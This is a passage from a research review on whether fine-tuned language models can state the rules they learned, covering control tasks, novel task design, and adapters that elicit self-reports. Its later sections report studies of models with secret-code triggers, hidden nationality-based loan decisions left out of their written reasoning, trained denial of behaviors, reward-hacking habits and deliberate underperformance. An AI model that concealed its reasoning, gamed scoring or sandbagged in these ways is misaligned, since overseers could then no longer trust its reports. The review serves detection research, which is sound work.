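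*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the task. The best way to do the task is therefore pure memorization, which makes the task a poor match for real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe could have learned the random tags. Its own method, which prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.5 percent on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe compared, although another test in the paper indicated the opposite.

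Researchers still use control tasks in this sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, presents them as a way to check whether a probe's accuracy means anything. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), from the same month, used two kinds with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes had to predict whether a piece of internal activity from one point in a model's written reasoning would help the model reach the right answer. Activity from earlier points helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among pieces of activity from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

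### A baseline from shuffled labels

Shuffled labels could also help measure a guess rate. For the mip task, an experimenter could fine-tune one copy of the model on six hundred correctly labelled numbers, and another on the same numbers with the labels "mip" and "tog" shuffled among them. The second copy would see the same proportion of each label but have no rule to learn. If it still said that the label depends on whether the last digit is larger than the first, it would be guessing, and the share of such answers would estimate *g*. Like the shuffled-name baseline, this would count guesses made after fine-tuning, when the model is less likely to refuse.

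The estimate could be too low. A copy that has memorized six hundred arbitrary labels might correctly reply that there is no rule, and the experimenter would then learn little about what a model guesses when it has learned a rule but cannot state it. The experimenter could teach a third copy a different rule, for example that a mip's middle digit is larger than its first. If that copy described the original rule more often than the memorizing copy did, the experimenter should use its rate as the estimate.

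## Choosing novel tasks and varying their difficulty

Experimenters need far fewer test answers when models seldom guess the rule being tested, and the usual way to get such a rule is to invent one. Renaming a city, drawing random numbers and making up a board game each rule out different explanations for a correct answer. Invented tasks also tend to be harder than familiar ones, so a model may fail to describe one because it is new or because it is difficult. Only an experiment that varies novelty and difficulty independently can separate their effects.

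### Kinds of novelty

The least novel tasks give a new name to a known thing, such as "City 50337" for Paris in *Connecting the Dots*. Nothing in the pretraining data links the two, so the model can't recite the answer. But it has already learned a lot about Paris, and may only have had to attach a new label to that knowledge. It could also guess Paris just because the city is famous.

Tasks that use new random values in a known form, such as Macbeth's preferences about condos, rule out both recitation and informed guessing, but the form is still familiar to the model.

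A third possibility is a new combination of known steps. Subtracted Table Lookup only involves finding an entry in a table and subtracting, but probably nobody has described doing this in the same order with Greek letters and colors, so the model has no ready description of the whole procedure to repeat. It can still guess the steps one at a time, as it did when the hidden step was addition.

Finally, the rules can be new, as in Hot Square Capture. A model can't have read about this game, and knowing other games would not lead it to expect that a piece can capture only from certain squares. But the rule's parts are familiar, since hot squares form a checkerboard and depend on whether a sum is even, so this kind of novelty differs from a new combination only in degree. A rule made of entirely new parts would be useless for the test, because neither the model nor the judge would have words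 for it.

When a rule is novel, the training examples also have to rule out every reasonable alternative, because the model can't fill gaps from what it already knows, as it can with a familiar rule. In the text adventure that Zheng and colleagues built, a guardian's class might determine the size of the weapon that defeats it, and its role might determine the weapon's color. Suppose the only examples are a ranger who is a prophet, defeated by a large red weapon, and a captain who is a chirurgeon, defeated by a short purple one. These examples would also fit a rule in which role determines size. Zheng and colleagues therefore included cases that change one attribute and keep the other fixed. Without such cases, a judge might reject a model's description of the rule even though it fits every training example.

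### Altered versions of familiar tasks

Another way to make a task new is to change one rule of a well-known task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks. One was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. Another was judging whether chess openings are legal with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all versions from 2023 or earlier, usually beat chance on the altered tasks but did substantially worse than on the originals.

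A model might fail such a task because it has misunderstood the instructions. Wu and colleagues checked for this with a much simpler question about the same altered conditions, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). This check works like a control task. GPT-4 usually passed, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain its lower scores on the main tasks.

They told the models the altered rule and tested whether the models could apply it. In a verbalization experiment, the experimenter would instead fine-tune a model on base-9 sums without mentioning the base, then ask it what it does with the numbers. The reply "I add them in the usual way" would be wrong and would show that the model was reciting the familiar rule, though the same reply would be correct in a test with ordinary sums. The experimenter would have to choose the sums carefully, because about a quarter of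 two-digit sums, such as 23 + 45, look the same in base 9 and base 10.

The 2023 results also suggest that familiarity depends on both how common the altered version is and how close it is to the original. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. When Wu and colleagues asked the models where to place the fingers on a retuned guitar, accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one. The exception was drop-D, a tuning many guitarists use.

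It is hard to alter a task without making it more difficult. Base 11 needs one more digit symbol than base 10, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. A model that finds a note of a transposed melody by first recalling it in the usual key needs two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of the original and altered tasks, but they concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

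*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, controls the comparison more tightly. Tighidet and colleagues took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each text by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones while keeping the structure. For example, if nine injured and five dead made fourteen casualties in the original, the new numbers also had to add up. They criticize an earlier benchmark, CofCa, for using different questions in its real and invented versions, because the difference in questions could explain the whole gap in scores.

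They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, every model did significantly worse on the invented versions. The loss for gpt-oss-20b, one of the models Ryd's team trained, was 7 percentage points. The largest loss on any type of question was 15.7 points, for the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

The models rarely gave the real-world answer to a question about an invented document, so they were not simply recalling facts. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found the opposite in two models, which kept falling back on memorized knowledge when a problem's premises contradicted it. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model. The results may differ because a contradicted fact can still be recalled, while an invented name has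 no stored fact attached to it. If so, an altered familiar task is better for catching recitation, and a task with new names or values is better for keeping old knowledge from interfering.

### Random weights for a hundred characters

The preference experiment by Plunkett and colleagues is the clearest use of random values. Models learned the five weights of each of 100 characters from 50 choices. A program produced the choices by scaling each attribute from 0 to 1, multiplying it by the character's weight for that attribute and adding the results. The character chose the option with the higher total. Suppose Macbeth's weights were −80 for ceiling height and +50 for floor area, and two condos differed only in these. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 would add −52 to the first condo's total, and scores of 0.2 and 0.6 would add 14 to the second's, so Macbeth would choose the second.

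To get a report, the researchers told the model to make a new decision as Macbeth but to output only how heavily it weighed each attribute, from −100 to 100. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers. GPT-4o's reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights it actually used, compared with 0.10 for the untrained model's reports. The weights it used therefore account for less than a third of the variation in its reports (0.54 squared is about 0.29).

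Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their own weights more accurately. They showed each model the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the halves. GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.74 and GPT-4o-mini's to 0.75. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people describing their own weights is about 0.80.

The improvement carried over to preferences the models had not been trained to have. For 100 characters who had not appeared in any of the fine-tuning, the models relied on their own ideas of what the character would want, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. After the training on reports, GPT-4o's correlation for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.40 to 0.70.

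These last figures are weaker evidence because they involve untrained preferences, where common sense can shape both the choice and the report. A model trained on text saying that people like low prices may choose the cheaper cereal and also say that price matters, even if its report doesn't draw on how it made the choice. Atkinson and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar result in Qwen3, where all but the smallest model they tested reported its preferences better than chance before any fine-tuning. Training models on random weights avoids this problem.

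Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are skeptical of many claims about self-knowledge in language models, but they credit this experiment with strong controls against the model working out the answer from the input. The experiment's novelty is limited in another way, because the question listed all five attributes and asked for a number beside each, so the model never had to say that it was weighing attributes. The questions about Hot Square Capture gave no such help, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

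### Traits that already have a name

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested a behavior that is much simpler to put into words, a preference for risky or safe options. They had GPT-4o write 500 multiple-choice questions, such as a choice between a guaranteed $50 and a 50% probability of $100, without words like "risk" or "chance". They fine-tuned one set of models to always take the riskier option and flipped every answer to train another set to take the safer one.

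They then asked the models for one word describing their behavior toward risk. One copy of GPT-4o trained on risky choices answered "bold" 54 percent of the time, "aggressive" 23 percent and "reckless" 20 percent. A copy trained on safe choices always said "cautious". Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o most often called itself "balanced", followed by "cautious". Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern across a wider set of questions.

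One objection is that risk-seeking is a common trait that people already have a word for. A reader who commented on *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* used this to explain why the risk-seeking models succeeded where models trained on games failed. People who take the riskier lottery often call themselves bold, so a model that learns to choose like them may also start to talk like them. No familiar type of person sees two Greek letters and subtracts their numbers, so a model that learns the lookup task doesn't pick up a self-description along with it.

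Experiments on models' internals give this objection some support. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices, a single steering vector was enough to make it identify its own attitude to risk. The vector for safe behavior also made certain words more likely, including "cautious" and words for "lower" or "reduce" in several languages. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that a single vector can produce the self-descriptions. This sort of fine-tuning may simply strengthen a trait that the model already represents, along with related vocabulary.

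Models trained on risky choices also described other people, such as "my friend Lucy", as rather risk-seeking, though less so than themselves. When Betley and colleagues added training examples in which other people made ordinary choices, nearly all of this effect disappeared, even for people who weren't in the examples, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly weakened. So a general rise in talk about risk can't fully explain how the models describe themselves.

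Their second experiment used a less familiar behavior. In the game Make Me Say, one player tries to get the other to say a secret codeword without using it. GPT-4o could not state the rules correctly. The researchers trained ten copies of it on games won with the codeword "bark", which never appeared in the training text. When asked which of 100 words they wanted the user to say, the copies gave "bark" an average probability of over 0.9. They did worse on questions about the goal of the game, but still beat the baseline.

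This only partly answers the objection. "Bark" is itself a ready-made word, and the conversations about trees and dogs point to it. Most of the questions about the goal asked the model to choose among descriptions, so they tested whether it could recognize the game, not whether it could explain it. The random weights are a better answer, since no trait word describes a weight of −80 on one attribute and +50 on another.

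It is also unclear how closely a trait word corresponds to behavior. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added steering vectors to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Vectors built from personality descriptions shifted the models' questionnaire answers about risk in 31 of 40 tests, but none of 40 tests showed a change in how much risk the models took in two gambling games. Vectors built from the models' own choices in those games changed the models' play in all 16 tests and had weak, inconsistent effects on their questionnaire answers.

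This conflicts with the single shared vector that Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because they obtained their vector by training and used a different model. Until someone resolves the conflict, anyone auditing a model that calls itself bold needs to check separately how it behaves because, unlike Betley and colleagues, they would not know how the model had learned to choose.

### Four senses of difficulty

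A rule can be difficult because it is hard to learn from examples, takes many steps to compute, takes a long time to state, or is one nobody would think of. These often go together, but they don't have to. The table compares four possible rules for labelling three-digit numbers "mip", and its entries are judgments.

| A number is a mip if | Steps to compute | Length of the statement | Likely guess? |
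|---|---|---|---|
| it is even | One | Short | Yes |
| its middle digit is 4 | One | Short | No |
| it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 | Several | Short | No |
| its first and last digits form one of 45 pairs drawn at random | One lookup | Very long | No |

A model might learn the last rule perfectly and still fail to recite 45 pairs, as most people would, so failing would be weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge. The middle-digit rule is a fairer test because the model only has to produce one short sentence, which it would be unlikely to guess.

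The table has no column for how hard each rule is to learn, because an experimenter has to measure this, for instance by counting the examples a model needs to reach 90 percent accuracy. Ease of learning is also a poor guide to whether a model can state the rule. Atkinson and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3 on the same 100 characters. After training, all five models' choices correlated at about 0.9 with the intended preferences, but only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, began to report those preferences. The reports of the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters were negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has explained why.

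The researchers then made learning harder for the 14-billion-parameter model by letting training change only some of its 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers could slow learning, but it made the model's reports markedly more accurate. The researchers suggest that information about a preference has to be stored early enough in the network for the parts that produce words to use it. If they are right, a model could state one of two equally difficult rules better than the other because training happened to store them in different places.

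The number of steps can matter more when a task is unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 two-, three- and four-digit addition problems in base 10 and in other bases. Its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, but much more slowly in base 10. A study that used only base 10 would have underestimated the effect of complexity. This result is about doing addition, and nobody has shown whether the same holds for stating a rule.

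### Tasks that are both new and hard

No two of the four tasks that Ryd's team used differ only in complexity or only in familiarity. Hot Square Capture is both less familiar and more complex than sorting, so when a model can explain sorting but not the game, either difference could explain the failure.

The same ambiguity affects tests of current models. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to reconstruct how chess positions could have come about. It failed to produce the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools, and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope suspects that the web contains too few worked explanations of such puzzles, but the long chains of exact deductions they require may also explain the failures. Separating the two causes would require puzzles with equally long chains of deductions on a subject that has plenty of worked explanations.

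A measure of complexity can also partly measure familiarity. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* scores its invented languages on a list of features meant to capture how complex their rules are. In a preliminary analysis, the feature that best predicted the models' performance was whether a rule used no typical English, which seems to measure unfamiliarity more than complexity.

Zheng and colleagues came closest to varying novelty and difficulty separately. They used four forms of rule. In the simplest, the guardian's class and role each add to the size of the weapon. In the second, the class determines the size and the role determines the color. In the third, the class determines whether the role controls size or color. In the fourth, one special role overrides everything else. Each form can use meaningful names, such as "dragon-blooded", or nonsense names, such as "krev_A".

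Performance varied considerably across the tasks but very little with the names. However, the rules were new to the models under either set of names, so the experiment did not compare novel rules with familiar ones. The examples were also in the prompt, so the results may not hold for rules learned through fine-tuning.

### A two-by-two design

An experimenter could fill the gap by crossing familiarity with complexity. The following design is an inference from these studies, and nobody appears to have run it in full on fine-tuned models. It extends the lookup task, with a separate copy of the model for each of four hidden rules. If the two letters stand for 11 and 7, and the color table has purple beside 18, green beside 4, blue beside 9 and yellow beside 2, the rules give these answers:

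| | Familiar | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Add the numbers: 18, purple | Subtract the smaller from the larger: 4, green |
| Complex | Add the numbers and halve the result: 9, blue | Subtract the smaller from the larger and halve the result: 2, yellow |

Addition and subtraction are a matched pair of equally simple tasks, but untrained models tend to guess only addition. The second pair halves the result of each. Half the sum has a common name, the average, and a schoolbook explanation, while half the difference has neither. The two numbers should be both even or both odd, so that halving gives a whole number.

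Subtraction is only mildly novel, so the design would be worth repeating with random values. For the mip task, the familiar rule could be that the last digit is even, and the novel rule could be that the last digit belongs to a randomly drawn set, such as 1, 4, 5, 7 and 8. Either rule makes 450 of the 900 three-digit numbers mips. There are 252 ways to choose five digits out of ten, so a blind guess at the random set would be right about 0.4 percent of the time. In the complex versions, the model would add all three digits and apply the same test to the last digit of the sum, which again gives 450 mips.

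This pair is flawed because "even" is a ready-made word for one set of digits, while the random set has no such word. Asking "Which last digits make a number a mip?" fixes this, because both answers are then lists of five digits. But the question also reveals that the last digit matters, much as the questions about condos revealed where to look. An experimenter could ask the open question first and this one in a separate conversation.

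The four copies should train on the same mix of examples and reach the same accuracy on new inputs before anyone compares their descriptions. It would help to train them further and ask again, because the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 began to report its preferences only late in training. Each cell also needs several rules and several training runs, because a single odd case could look like an effect of novelty or complexity. For example, GPT-3.5 could define x − 1 but not x + 5.

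### Reading the pattern of results

In the next table, the model passes on a familiar rule if it usually states the rule correctly. Familiar rules are controls, so they only have to show that the test works. The model passes on a novel rule only if its score is clearly above the guess rate.

| Simple familiar | Complex familiar | Simple novel | Complex novel | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
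| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | The model can state rules of this kind that it learned in training |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Novelty is the obstacle, and the two passes may be guesses or stock descriptions |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | The extra step is the obstacle |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Novelty and the extra step are an obstacle only in combination |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Either novelty or the extra step is enough to prevent a description |
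| Fail | Pass or fail | Fail | Fail | The question, the grading or the training is probably at fault |

It would be odd for a model to state the complex novel rule but miss an easier one, or to state a novel rule after failing the simplest control. The first step would be to check the answers marked wrong, in case the judge rejected a correct answer because of unexpected wording. If the grading is correct, the most likely explanation is a quirk of one particular rule, and testing other rules of the same type should show whether the pattern persists.

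The readings also assume that the model learned the rule the experimenter intended. This is easy to check in the lookup task because the four rules lead to different colors. If a copy that should subtract answers purple for 11 and 7, it has added them, and it should describe its rule as addition.

The results for sorting and Hot Square Capture correspond roughly to the first and fourth columns, since the models passed on the simple familiar task and failed on the complex novel one. Four of the six rows begin with a pass and end with a failure, each for a different reason. Comparing the scores for how well the models explained Subtracted Table Lookup and its addition variant would be a first step towards choosing between these reasons.

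## What it shows when a model fails

After training, Llama 3.1 8B could play Hot Square Capture but could not say when a piece may capture. The model may have had no access to what it had learned, but the training, the question or the rule itself could also have caused the failure. Each of these explanations needs its own check. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with people who can do something they cannot explain.

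### Two requirements from research on people

In a typical experiment, people memorize strings of letters without being told that the strings follow hidden rules. They then judge whether new strings are acceptable. They do better than chance but cannot state the rules. Psychologists call this implicit learning, and some took the result as proof that people can learn abstract rules unconsciously.

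In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (1994), Shanks and St. John reviewed this and several other kinds of experiment and concluded that none had satisfactorily established unconscious learning. They argued that a test of what people know must meet two requirements. The question must ask for the knowledge that actually produces the performance (the "information criterion"), and it must be able to detect all the relevant knowledge a person is aware of, including weak or uncertain knowledge (the "sensitivity criterion"). A handbook chapter, *Implicit Learning* (2023), illustrates both requirements with examples.

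In 1978, for instance, Reber and Allen noticed that their participants could name many of the permitted and forbidden pairs of letters. Knowing the pairs was enough to explain how well the participants judged new strings. But Reber and Allen credited the performance to rules. They concluded that the knowledge was unconscious because the participants could not state those rules, when they should have considered whether the participants could state the pairs.

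A test's sensitivity can depend on how hard participants try. In 1994, Reed and Johnson found that people who had practiced responding to a sequence of signals could not recognize it afterwards. When Shanks and Johnstone repeated the experiment in 1999 and paid participants for each correct decision, recognition was very high.

Random error can also make knowledge look unreportable. Suppose a language model states a rule correctly in 20 percent of its answers. If an experimenter collects only ten answers, there is about an 11 percent chance that all ten will be wrong. Anyone who tests thirty rules this way and picks out those with good task accuracy and no correct statements will find a few by chance.

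However, a more sensitive question needs its own baseline. A language model can pick the right description from a list because that description resembles the training inputs, just as people can recognize a string because it feels familiar, without knowing anything they could put into words.

### The model learned something else

A model that has learned a shortcut may describe it accurately and get no credit. Ryd's team saw signs of narrow learning in the main experiment. After learning to sort lists, the models often did notably worse on slightly different tests, such as inserting a new number in the right place in a sorted list. A general method for ordering numbers should handle both tasks. The team acknowledges that such narrow solutions may be harder to put into words and less likely to be ones a person could follow.

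In the mip task, a model could store a label for each pair of first and last digits, which would be the equivalent of knowing letter pairs. To detect this, an experimenter could leave some pairs out of the training data, for example by removing every number that starts with 7 and ends with 9. A model that compares the digits would still call 719 a mip, but a model that stored pairs would have to guess. The experimenter could fairly ask the second model which label goes with a particular pair.

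Hot Square Capture allows a similar check. When the two pieces stand side by side, a model that has learned the capture rule should capture from every hot square and never try to capture from a cold one. A model could fail this test and still have high overall accuracy, because so many positions are draws. If a model fails, we should not expect it to state the rule.

Evidence from rules learned in the prompt also suggests that a model can perform a task well without being able to describe the rule well. Zheng and colleagues compared how well models stated the rules of their text adventures with how efficiently they played. Across 48 combinations of model and task, the correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. They note that a model may succeed by retrieving examples it has seen without working out a rule.

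### The knowledge is tied to one kind of prompt

A model may have learned the right rule in a form it can use only when given the training prompt. Ryd's team deliberately trained its models in one very specific setting to find out whether they could describe a task without general knowledge of it. The model had to do the same task in all ten wordings of the prompt. The team recommends repeating the experiment with models that have learned similar tasks in more general ways.

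An experimenter could also find where a model stops being able to use its knowledge by moving in small steps from the training prompt to the open question. The model would first choose a move from the usual kind of prompt, then answer in words whether White can capture from b2 when Black is on b3, then list the squares from which a piece can capture, and finally state the rule. If it gets the list right but not the rule, it has learned which squares matter but cannot summarize them. If it fails at the first question in words, its knowledge probably works only for producing moves.

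The intermediate questions reveal part of the answer, since asking about b2 suggests that location matters. Each step therefore needs a comparison with a copy of the model that learned a different capture rule.

### Damage from training, or a bad question

Long training can leave a model unable to write anything coherent about a task, as it did with chess. To check for such damage, an experimenter could put the rule in the prompt and ask the trained model to restate it in different words. A model that cannot restate a rule in its prompt will not be able to state one it learned from examples, even if it has learned the rule well. Repeating this check throughout training would show when the damage began.

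Every model may also fail a test because the wording is confusing or the scoring is too strict. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) addresses this problem directly, though it concerns what happens inside a network during an answer, not rules learned in training. The experimenters altered the internal activity of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. In "sham" trials they altered nothing, so a model that always reported a change would score at chance. No model reported the changes well enough to count as detecting them.

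That result could have meant that the test was impossible. To check, the experimenters fine-tuned a model to make exactly this report and gave it the same test, using alterations that were not in its training. It correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials. The question and the scoring were evidently sound, and a model could use information about the alteration in its answer. This makes the other models' failures more informative, although they still do not show whether those models lacked an ability or just had no practice.

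For rules learned in training, the experimenter can make the question more sensitive without teaching the model to answer it. One way is to compare the probabilities that two copies of the model give to the same statement of the rule, much as Treutlein and colleagues did with answers about biased coins.

Psychologists have also used confidence ratings in the same way. If people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, they have some awareness of what their answers are based on. *Implicit Learning* describes an experiment in which confidence had no relation to accuracy when participants rated it on a scale from 50 to 100. A later study repeated that result, but found a relation when participants had only two levels of confidence to choose from. An experimenter could ask a language model whether it is sure of its description or guessing, and check whether its answers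 are correct more often when it says it is sure.

### The procedure has no simple wording

Nobody can state in a sentence how to find the best move in chess, so we learn little about a model when it can't either. In the game Hot Square Capture, the capture rule fits in one sentence, but the model trained on the best moves, and choosing those requires looking ahead. There may be no short answer to "Why did you move there?", so only a question about the rules, such as "When can a piece capture?", fairly tests whether the model can state something simple.

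An experimenter can check whether a usable wording exists by searching for a short instruction that lets an untrained copy of the model do the task. If there is one, the trained model's failure to describe what it learned cannot be due to a lack of words. In Subtracted Table Lookup, the sentence "subtract the smaller number from the larger and find the color beside the result" is enough, so a failure there would be very informative.

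Even when a rule has a short wording, a learner may not be able to find it. Shanks and St. John describe a 1988 experiment in which Hayes and Broadbent had people try to make a computer "person" friendly by choosing how to behave towards it. Attitudes ran from 1 (very unfriendly) to 12 (loving). In one version, the computer's attitude was the participant's latest choice minus 2, plus a random −1, 0 or 1. In the other, the same formula applied to the choice before the latest one.

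People learned to play both versions but could accurately describe only the first version's rule, though the two rules are equally short. Hayes and Broadbent proposed that separate conscious and unconscious systems had learned the two versions. Their main evidence was that a distracting second task had opposite effects on the two, but Green and Shanks failed to reproduce this result. People's poor descriptions of the second rule did not by themselves show that they had a separate kind of knowledge.

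### A model that does not mention what it uses

A model may also leave out something it could report. In 2025, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to recommend approving or rejecting loans. Each application gave the person's nationality, age, gender, education, occupation, income and expenses. The correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model wrote its reasoning before each recommendation.

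The model learned the rule in about 150 training steps and then followed it in about 99.5 percent of 2,000 new cases. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 percent of its responses, compared with 42.8 percent before training. Usually the word was only part of a summary of the application, and the model never gave nationality as a reason for its decision.

The reasons the model did give changed with the applicant's nationality. Two applications described the same 65-year-old administrator, whose expenses exceeded income by $1,090 a year. When the applicant was Canadian, the model wrote that the deficit was too small to be a major concern and approved the loan. When the applicant was American, it treated the deficit as a serious risk and rejected the loan.

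The researchers then took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application and kept the reasoning fixed. About 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same. The written reasoning therefore largely determined the recommendation, even though it omitted the nationality that had shaped it. When they let the model continue writing after the fixed text, the figure fell to 75 percent. It fell to about 37 percent when they deleted the second half of the reasoning and had the model rewrite it.

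In a follow-up, the trained model had to answer without any reasoning, and it still gave mostly the same recommendations. It could apply the rule in a single forward pass, so it didn't need to write the rule down. Reinforcement learning also strengthens only what a model already produces, so it could not have reinforced "approve because the applicant is Canadian" if the model never wrote that during training.

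Chat models may avoid giving nationality as a reason because discrimination is unacceptable, so the researchers also tried rules based on more defensible factors, such as education and occupation. During training, the model cited the deciding factor slightly more often for some rules and slightly less often for others. The researchers call these results preliminary because their judge model did not reliably identify when a response really used a factor.

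These figures all measure whether the model mentioned nationality unprompted, so they do not show whether it could have named nationality if asked. To find out, an experimenter would ask in a new conversation which parts of an application decide the outcome. Ideally, the experimenter would also test a harmless rule, such as approving applicants whose age is an even number, because a model might deny discriminating by nationality even if it could tell that it did. If the model still answers incorrectly, the next step is to train it to report what it has learned and see whether it then answers correctly.

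### Training models to report

Researchers can train models to describe hidden behaviors that the researchers already know, and then test them on behaviors the models have never described. Plunkett and colleagues did this for preferences, and the models' reports became more accurate. Sherburn and colleagues had little success with written rules in GPT-3. Two more recent methods put the training into an adapter, a small set of added weights that researchers can attach to many fine-tuned copies of one model.

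In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2026, first posted October 2025), Goel, Kim and colleagues present a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to bring up a different topic when a message started with a secret code. For example, one copy of Qwen3-8B compared language models to basketball stars if the message began "Your SEP code is 432", followed by any three digits, and answered normally if the code was wrong.

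They then trained one adapter on 4,660 of the copies, so that each copy with the adapter attached would give its own topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?" They tested the adapter on the other 100 copies, whose topics had not appeared in its training. A judge model rated how close each answer was to the truth, from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Hiding the topic behind an invisible character instead of a code hardly affected the result.

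A question that had revealed almost nothing about these copies' topics got nearly perfect answers after a little added training. An auditor who had asked it only before that training would have wrongly concluded that the copies held no readable trace of their topics.

When the adapter fails, however, the result is hard to interpret. The adapter trained on topics scored only 1.25 on copies of Qwen3-4B that had learned news stories, while an adapter trained on news scored 4.22. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code, and these failed on all 100 test copies for each of five models. They suggest that a network may be able to check a code without being able to produce it, as a computer can check a password against a scrambled version that it cannot unscramble. The same may be true of a learned rule if the model can recognize when the rule applies but has no easy way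 to write it out.

Shenoy and colleagues extended the method in April 2026 with their introspection adapters. They fine-tuned 682 models in eight categories of behavior. One model introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and another always chose the cheapest home. They removed explicit references to these behaviors from the training text so that the adapter could not just pick up a phrase from it. They first trained the adapter to describe the behaviors, then trained it to favor accurate reports over invented ones.

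They tested the adapter on versions of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained in quite different ways:

| Test models | Measure | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models trained to hide a behavior and deny it | How often an investigating AI agent's ten guesses include the behavior | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 models that answer harmful requests in code | How often five guesses drawn from the reports include the behavior | 57.8% | None given |
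| 1 model with 52 habits that exploit a flawed scoring system | Habits admitted in 100 answers | 16 | 2 without the adapter |
| 2 models that underperform on purpose | Share of answers that claim underperformance | 33.0% | 15.8% for the 56 models in the first row |

The first row is the clearest case of models failing to report what they have learned. Those models had been trained to deny their behavior, but with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described it correctly at least some of the time. Reports also tended to be incomplete. The nine models in the second row reported answering harmful requests but never mentioned the code, and the model with 52 habits never said that it was trying to earn a high score.

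Most of these behaviors are things a model does, such as flattering the user, rather than steps in a computation. A reader of *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* suggested trying Diff Interpretation Tuning on the models that failed in that paper, but nobody appears to have published this test. For the lookup task, an experimenter could train an adapter on copies that add, multiply or take the larger number, then attach it to a copy that subtracts. If that copy reported subtraction, and the original model with the same adapter did not, the information must already have been available in the copy.

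Training a model to report can also change what it reports on. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behavior when users pushed back, and the training changed that behavior. Their Llama model changed most, and its predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training. An experimenter therefore has to measure the behavior again after any such training.

### Who is doing the reading?

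A serious objection to using adapters as evidence about self-knowledge is that an adapter might learn to translate patterns inside the network into words, as a separate instrument would. The information would then be present in the network, but the model itself would be unable to report it.

The adapter cannot be supplying the whole answer. Shenoy and colleagues attach the same one to every model, so any correct difference between two models' reports must come from the models. Very small adapters also work. Adding one fixed vector at a single layer of Qwen3-14B made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent, and a minimal adapter at one layer did 68.9 percent as well as the full one. Adapters this small have hardly any room for a general translator, which is why Shenoy and colleagues believe the adapter brings out an ability the model already has. They do not claim that this is introspection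 in a strict sense.

When the adapters report behaviors the model doesn't have, as they often do on the original model, those behaviors mostly come from the adapter's own training. We would expect this if the adapter had learned a list of likely answers and a way to choose among them.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested adapters on 213 fine-tuned models that people had shared online for ordinary purposes. The adapters had to report whether a model had become safer or riskier than its original in areas such as fraud or malware. On new models and new areas, a standard adapter scored 35.3 on average and an improved design 41.3. Without an adapter, the models scored 14.9, which is below the 25.6 for random guessing.

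A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity scored 36.8, about the same as the standard adapter. The classifier is not the model describing itself, so a score of this size does not require self-description. To find where the judgment formed, Yoshida and colleagues then took pairs of models, one safer and one riskier, and swapped parts of their activity just before the word "safer" or "riskier". Swapping the outputs of the original weights in late layers changed the answer much more than swapping what the adapters and the fine-tuning had added. That favors the view that the model forms much of the judgment itself, but the adapters also operate in earlier layers and could have changed what reached those weights.

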